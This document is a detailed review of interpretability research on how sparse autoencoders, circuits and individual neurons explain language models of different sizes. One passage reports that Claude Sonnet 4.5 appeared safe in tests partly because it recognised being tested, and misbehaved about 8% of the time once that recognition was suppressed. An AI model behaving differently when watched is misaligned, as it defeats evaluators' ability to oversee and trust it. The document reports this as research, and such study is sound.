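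Bushnaq began the discussion in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, arguing that many people outside the field don't realise how much performance autoencoders destroy. The GPT-4 result was the best he knew of on the compute measure. He guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1% and 10%, or worse, though he found most papers' results hard to convert to this measure. All these figures come from inserting one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

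The 10% figure does not mean that researchers understand a tenth of GPT-4. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have been very capable, and nobody understood such models either. Converting loss to compute also requires an accurate curve relating the two for that model, which outsiders usually lack. Others in the discussion replied that autoencoders might be useful even if they reduce performance a lot, and that researchers should judge them by what they help people do.

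Some of the lost performance may come from how researchers train autoencoders. The usual training only teaches the autoencoder to reproduce the model's activations, so it penalizes an error that ruins a prediction no more than any other error of the same size. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) significantly reduced the gap in loss by adding a brief round of training that also matched the language model's predictions.

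Labels also become less reliable as dictionaries grow. Automated scoring barely penalises explanations that are too broad, as with the neuron for "2000". Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

A dictionary lists what a model represents at one point in its computation. Researchers trace circuits to find out how the model uses that information. In 2023 most known circuits came from models no larger than GPT-2 small, so Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023).

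"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model must work out which answer is right and then produce the matching letter. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of its answers. The full model scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. Choosing the letter was therefore a skill that only the larger model had, and researchers could not have found its circuit by studying the smaller one.

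Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer adds directly to the score of the correct letter. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward layers, 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check that these components control the answer, they ran the model on one question and replaced the components' outputs with those from another question with a different correct letter. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter, and this recovered most of its accuracy.

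The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without harming performance. They suspected that these dimensions represented something like "third item in a list".

To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the dimensions partly encode position in a list and partly encode the specific letters A to D. When the options were labelled with numbers, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

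The methods for locating important components worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation of what those components compute was incomplete. Model size may not be why, since Wang and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2 small also failed its hardest test. Lieberum and colleagues also left out how Chinchilla determines the right answer, which is most of what MMLU tests and probably much harder to trace.

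Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across sizes more systematically in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits for simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at many points in training. The components for each task appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes, and larger models often used the same algorithm as smaller ones. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training while the algorithm stayed the same. Circuits tended to be larger in larger models, so there was more to trace even when the algorithm hadn't changed.

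That result is encouraging for people who study small models, but it covers only tasks that small models can do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found the intermediate step for Texas, examined a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic's researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with a large set of sparse features and, for one prompt at a time, calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others. They used these influences to draw a graph from the prompt to the answer.

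The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one token instead of another. The figure also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what satisfied them, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude's behaviour people can explain. No matching figure exists for a smaller Claude model, so we can't tell from this result whether the graphs explain a smaller share of prompts as models get larger.

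Other evidence suggests that the parts responsible for a skill may change as models grow. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish the roles in a sentence, such as who did something and when, in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They removed the neurons associated with one role, trained the model to answer questions about roles, and measured its score on that role. The table gives the change in this score, in percentage points, for four models that they trained themselves.

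| Parameters, excluding embeddings | "Agent" neurons removed | "Time" neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |

Removing the "Agent" neurons, which respond to whoever performs the action, hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations and warn that a circuit found in a small model may not keep its function in a larger one. The neurons for time mattered at every size, while removing those for place and manner had little consistent effect.

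These numbers are tentative because each comes from a single training run. The scores were also very low, and the smallest model's fell 2.9 points to zero. The researchers repeated the "Agent" test five times each on versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with up to 410 million parameters and again found that the neurons mattered less in larger models, but even these models are tiny by current standards.

The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible because an algorithm can stay the same while the model spreads it over more parts. Someone studying the whole circuit might then recognise the algorithm, while someone looking for particular neurons would not.

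### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

By 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, explains why it turned to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. It later considered this a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error would let researchers do. Practical tests were more informative. The team expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look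 for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about a person or place.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in safety tests, partly because it could recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

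The team also gave technical reasons to doubt that full reverse-engineering was within reach:

- Autoencoders leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the error isn't just interference.
- Models can repair themselves when researchers remove a part, as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small do, and this makes experiments hard to interpret.
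- Features can be in superposition across several layers, where a tool that examines one layer can't separate them.
- Newer models write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

The last reason is the most relevant to capability. A circuit for one token may remain just as readable while the behaviour that matters comes to depend on thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random. The team suspects that networks contain both legible structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb.

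The decision was also partly strategic, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and values results in the next two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives soon. A group with more time might reasonably choose differently, and the post calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". One person replied that the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founding figures, is more pessimistic. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

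Researchers had not reached agreement by November 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions. They list several known faults in sparse autoencoders besides dead features. Some dictionaries contain duplicates, some split one concept into several narrower ones, and two training runs on the same model can produce different features. They also list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems.

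### Whether coverage falls as models grow

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and say it risks widening as models scale. A wider gap doesn't by itself confirm the coverage claim, because more capable models would leave more unexplained even if researchers could always explain a tenth of what a model does.

The best evidence about the share is Gao and colleagues' comparison within the GPT-4 family, because it applies one method to models that differ mainly in size. It supports the coverage claim for sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of features. It is less clear whether the claim holds when the number of features grows with the model. To settle this, researchers would need to use the same fraction of each model's training compute on its autoencoder and report the compute-equivalent loss across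 a series of model sizes. Nobody has published such a test, and the 10% figure for GPT-4 provides only one of the data points it would need.

A steady percentage could also hide a decline. A participant in the discussion Bushnaq started pointed out that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a great deal, while GPT-4 might still handle most common tokens with only 5% of its circuits left.

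The evidence is weaker for circuits. Researchers can still trace simple tasks in larger models, but they have hardly tested how coverage of harder behaviour changes with size. The coverage claim is therefore probably true of current dictionary methods at a fixed level of effort, but unproven for circuit analysis. Neither result establishes the scaling claim. Autoencoders also can't show whether the model's own units become harder to read, because they replace those units with new ones.

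## Reading individual neurons in small and large models

Researchers can test whether individual neurons become harder to read as models grow by taking neurons from models of different sizes and checking how well a person or another language model can explain what each one does. Studies from 2023 mostly found that size made neurons harder to explain or made no difference. In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons of large language models are far more readable than the field had believed.

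### GPT-4 as a reader of GPT-2

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. For each neuron, the team, which included Steven Bills and Nick Cammarata, gave GPT-4 passages with the neuron's activity marked next to every token and had it write an explanation. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activity and the activity GPT-4 predicted from the explanation.

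This score is lower when an explanation misses one of a polysemantic neuron's uses. In an invented example, a neuron's real activities on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the explanation leads GPT-4 to guess 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. If the neuron also had a second use that the explanation missed, so that its real activities were 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, the same guesses would score only 0.61.

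Most neurons scored much lower. In the layer the team used for comparisons, the average score was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. The team also searched for weighted mixes of neurons with high scores, and these averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the single neurons. The comparison favours the mixes, since the team picked them for their scores, but it helped persuade people that neurons were the wrong thing to study.

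When the team repeated the procedure on larger models, scores fell sharply ("plummet", in Bau Lab's words). Each neuron in a larger model may respond to a larger number of unrelated things, which would support the scaling claim. Or each may respond to a single thing that is rarer and more specific, which a one-sentence label based on a few passages could easily miss. The result would then support only the coverage claim.

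OpenAI also found that explanations scored higher on average when a more capable model wrote them. Scores rose again when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. But scores rose slowly as the explainer got larger, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. On this evidence, a larger explainer only partly offset the drop in scores from enlarging the studied model.

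Generating explanations has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. The group also found that models' explanations resembled human ones. Lower costs make it practical to label whole models but don't solve the problem of labels that are too broad.

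*Neurons in large language models*, an early comparison across model sizes, suggests the opposite. It examines models of up to 66 billion parameters and reports that larger models have more neurons that detect a particular token or short phrase, which are about the easiest kind to describe. Larger models also have more dead neurons, which never activate on a large and varied collection of text. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons are dead. The share of readable neurons in a large model therefore depends on whether the researcher counts the dead ones.

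### Human judges and image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human judges to assess interpretability. Its measurements are more careful than most, but it covers only image models, so it applies to language models by analogy at best.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (roughly, an image model's counterpart of a neuron) and nine that barely did. They then picked which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to about 85%.

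People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, even when the training set grew from one million images to 400 million. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. A second version of the task used synthetic reference images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Scores in that version tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose, while accuracy made no difference with natural images.

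Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that designers will have to aim for interpretability explicitly. But their nine models differ in design as well as size, and the largest is only 13 times the size of the smallest. The 80% figure also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones in the test collection that activated the neuron most and least. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images.

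Polysemantic units can also score well on the task, even though they don't represent any one thing. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the nine reference images will probably include both, and a participant who then sees a car next to a tree will pick the car.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers usually call InceptionV1, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks that he and the rest of the field misread such neurons. He presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

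Cammarata first challenges the evidence for superposition in that network. *Zoom In* showed a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car feature in the dog neurons, some later neuron should have combined their outputs to recover it. He finds that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required form. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

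Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added ordinary improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he judges 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is evidence against the design-cost claim, at least for images, because changes meant to improve learning also made the network easier to interpret.

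Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them "broadly legible". He found that neurons in a small network cover coarser concepts. A small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This differs from the theory of superposition, which predicts that a small network will pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

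Both he and Zimmermann and colleagues found that size makes little difference to how readable an image model's neurons are, though they disagree about how readable the neurons are. "Broadly legible" is one researcher's description, which is weaker evidence than the answers of people who had no stake in the outcome.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The gated neurons in most current models can have positive or negative activity, and he counted these as separate "poles." Positive activity adds the neuron's second learned vector to the residual stream and negative activity subtracts it, so the two poles can have quite different effects. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He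 says he found similar results in mixture-of-experts models and in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

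He cares more about why concepts share a neuron than about how many do. Under superposition, the network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about one concept from the others that share its neuron. Under recursive generalization, those concepts are related, and a researcher can work out how.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, feature directions may still overlap elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition exists in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Both views are compatible with the overlapping token vectors that Liu and colleagues measured, because those vectors belong to the residual stream.

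### Strong activations in a larger model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with more systematic experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time by switching off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the active experts on each pass through the model. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect.

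The 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when measured in compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model like Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.94, and a 2.9% rise would bring it to about 1.99. A model trained with a quarter of the compute would have about the same loss. The formula doesn't describe Qwen's models, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute more than one would expect from the small percentage.

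The ablation also left out the shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts the router chooses. A reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. By either figure, most active neurons have little effect on a given token.

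Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in each. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

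Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that could be undone.
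- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result comes from the least demanding of these tests. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can easily tell a passage about Denver from random text. The test would rarely reveal that the neuron doesn't respond to half of what its description covers, which was the fault Huang and colleagues found in the 2023 explanations.

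The simulation is closer to the strict test of replacing a neuron with its written explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation could undo 8. A score of 73% would mean the description undid 73% of those 8 units, or about 5.8. This is impressive for a short piece of text, but it applies to a single neuron when it is strongly active. If researchers simulated thousands of neurons at once, the errors could build up.

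The writing test is the most convincing, because a vague or mistaken description would be a poor guide to producing record activations. But it tests only the top of the neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions also work best there.

### Circuits and groups of neurons

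A readable neuron is useful mainly if researchers can also follow how neurons combine to produce an answer. Other studies examined this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. They used sentences that require a verb to agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". For each sentence, they measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They kept a circuit, fixed everything else at its average, and calculated

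faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, to check that little of the ability survived.

Each entry of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, but earlier comparisons treated these entries as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, they got circuits about 100 times smaller. They then closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders with a better method of estimating how much each unit affects the answer, after which about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. Additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

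They also found a circuit in Llama for questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Anthropic had traced the same kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. Small sets of Llama's neurons encode intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activity changes the answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, while most earlier work looked at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

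In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that each neuron adds only one concept, because a neuron could add "John" in one context and something else in another. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

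*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Because neurons need no extra training, they are useful even when they only match trained methods.

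The largest of these studies is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all affiliated with Goodfire, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts without choosing the behaviours in advance. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt and linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. An algorithm then divided this network into small communities.

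One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it by removing neurons and measuring the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, along with four neurons that are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

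Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so they seem to be redundant. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues found no evidence of the expected effect when they swapped a neuron's value between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is". If several neurons contribute the same information, changing one of them may have little effect even when its explanation is correct.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, including ones for addition, closing parentheses and copying a file name from earlier in the text. They then checked how many new prompts these communities help explain, requiring a community to be necessary for the prediction and nearly sufficient within the layers tested. In a 32-layer model, a community explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts, at least four layers for 8.7%, and at least twelve for 3.3%.

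The method did not explain any layer for the other 89.7% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues think that some of these predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons, and that for others their method missed small communities. A model can therefore have mostly readable neurons while most of its predictions remain unexplained.

### Objections to the 2026 claims

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic praise and strong criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think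 it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

All three commented in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their experiments, so Potts's objection has less force now. Hilton's objection doesn't depend on them. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. A researcher may correctly label a neuron "Titanic" and still not know how thousands of neurons and attention heads together produce a proof or a plan. The community study found partial explanations for about a tenth of prompts, which supports Hilton's general point, but nobody can check his estimate without an agreed unit of understanding.

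Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the result was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability in the first place to explain and predict surprising behaviour. Success on familiar text says little about that. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones:

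- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random gibberish
- odd tokens that are known to make models misbehave
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

It also suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, help people predict what the model will do better than they could from the prompt alone. The description of the Colorado neuron might not meet this standard, since anyone can see that a passage is about Colorado. The description of the "John" neuron does a little better, because it identifies which part of the model supplies the name.

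This objection also applies to the community study. Its main prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, which are more orderly than much of what people type into a chatbot. Coverage could be lower on conversations or jailbreaks and higher on some other kinds of text, such as repetitive computer code, so the 10.3% depends on that mixture of prompts as much as on the model.

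### Why the figures changed after 2023

The table shows how far the reported results moved in three years, and how little the measures have in common.

| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that count as interpretable on the most generous measure | about 1.7% |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer transformer | Median rating of a neuron by a person, out of 14 | 0 |
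| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text | 95% |
| Shilov and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts with at least one layer's contribution explained | 10.3% |

The 1.7% is Cammarata's own summary of the OpenAI project, which he started.

Better tools account for part of the change. Arora and colleagues made circuits about 100 times smaller within a single model by measuring the right quantity, so neither a newer model nor a looser criterion explains the gain. A poor tool can also make a clean neuron look messy. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool considered only the text before each token. When he checked those cases himself, he found that the neuron was often detecting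 that "boat" came next. The models that explain neurons have also improved. GPT-4 wrote its labels in 2023 from a handful of passages, while agents in 2026 can experiment on a neuron before describing it.

Newer designs probably help too. The retrained InceptionV1 is the best evidence, because its last layer went from almost unreadable to almost fully readable while its size and training data stayed the same. There is less evidence for language models, although OpenAI found in 2023 that changing a model's activation function improved its neurons' explanation scores. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different models and different methods. To separate the effects of model and method, researchers could apply the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B and Cammarata's audit to GPT-2 XL.

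The criteria have also become looser. Bricken and colleagues' rater judged each neuron's activity at every level, from weak to strong, while Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the strongest few percent at each end. Cammarata admits that his 90% depends on where he sets the threshold. The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activity extends to other voyages and to steam engines, and he counts all of this as one function, where a stricter judge might count two or three. When he examined small samples more closely and looked only at strong activity, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

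Counting poles instead of whole neurons raises the figure further. If 90% of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have a single function in only about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two functions, one for positive activity and one for negative. Counting poles is a reasonable way to describe a gated neuron, but scoring whole neurons would give a lower number.

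Looser criteria can't explain the whole difference, because neither a neuron's activity on newly written text nor the faithfulness of a 200-neuron circuit depends on what anyone counts as one thing. The 2023 studies underestimated how interpretable neurons are, and the 90% figure is probably too high by their standards. How much of the difference comes from each cause is still unknown.

### One measure across many models

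Testing the scaling claim requires applying the same measure to language models of different sizes, which most of the 2026 studies don't do. Tigges and colleagues examined a single model. Cammarata's estimates cover models of very different sizes, but the models also differ in design and training data.

inneratom-ai came closest in late November 2026. They took the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's experiment as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts.

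In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
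|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Following a whole prediction would therefore require far more reading in a larger model, even if every neuron were clear. This supports the scaling claim for whole models, but it doesn't show that individual neurons become harder to read.

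The fixed limit may even understate the increase. A 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger fraction of training compute for a strong model than for a weak one. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, that fraction is about a third for a model of 270 million parameters and about two-thirds for one of 27 billion. Developers train Gemma models on much more text than that, so the exact fractions don't apply. Still, a limit equivalent to the same fraction of compute for every model would probably have required the larger models to keep even more neurons.

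inneratom-ai also found a complication with mixtures of experts. Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activity falls on few distinct tokens. In two models, much of this came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The team hadn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

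A model can need few neurons without those neurons being readable, so OpenAI's 2023 result is still the only broad readability trend for language models that covers several sizes. Its scores fell as models grew, but researchers have since improved the method. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure next with a labelling study. If they applied the same labelling rules to every model in a family such as Gemma 3, the results would give direct evidence on whether single neurons get harder to read with scale.

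## Activation functions and expert layers

Cammarata's retrained image model became far easier to interpret with no change in its size or training data, so interpretability depends on a network's design as well as its size. In language models, researchers have experimented mainly with changing the activation function, which sets how a neuron responds to the pattern it detects, and with dividing layers into experts. Some of these changes make a model both more capable and easier to interpret, some trade one for the other, and a few seem to make both worse.

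### Softmax linear units

Many transformers of the early 2020s used an activation function called GELU, which treats each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If x is the list of inputs to all the layer's neurons, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. A feature that sits on one neuron might give the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over four might give (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 4. In the first, the active neuron has a softmax value of 0.89, so its activity is about 3.5. In the second, each active neuron has a softmax value of 0.22 and an activity of 0.44, which cuts the vector's length to 0.88. SoLU therefore weakens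 features that are spread over several neurons, which creates pressure during training to give each feature its own neuron.

The researchers trained SoLU models and ordinary ones at a range of sizes, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. At each of five sizes, raters examined 60 neurons from each type of model without knowing which type a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The researchers suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

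The ordinary models also provide some evidence on the scaling claim. About a third of their neurons seemed interpretable at every size, whereas OpenAI's automated scores fell as models grew. But the samples were small, and the raters saw only strong activations. The team later became more pessimistic about this measure, and Bricken and colleagues rated the full range of activity instead.

### What the extra normalisation layer lets back in

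A model that used SoLU on its own performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models.

Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this penalty. At every size, the modified model performed about as well as an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. Benchmark scores were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. The 35% and 60% figures come from comparing ordinary models with these modified models, but the raters looked at neurons' activity before the LayerNorm step.

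In the example, LayerNorm changes the feature on one neuron to 2.6 on that neuron and −0.4 on the other seven, and changes the spread-out feature to (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). Both vectors now have length 2.8, so the later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength again.

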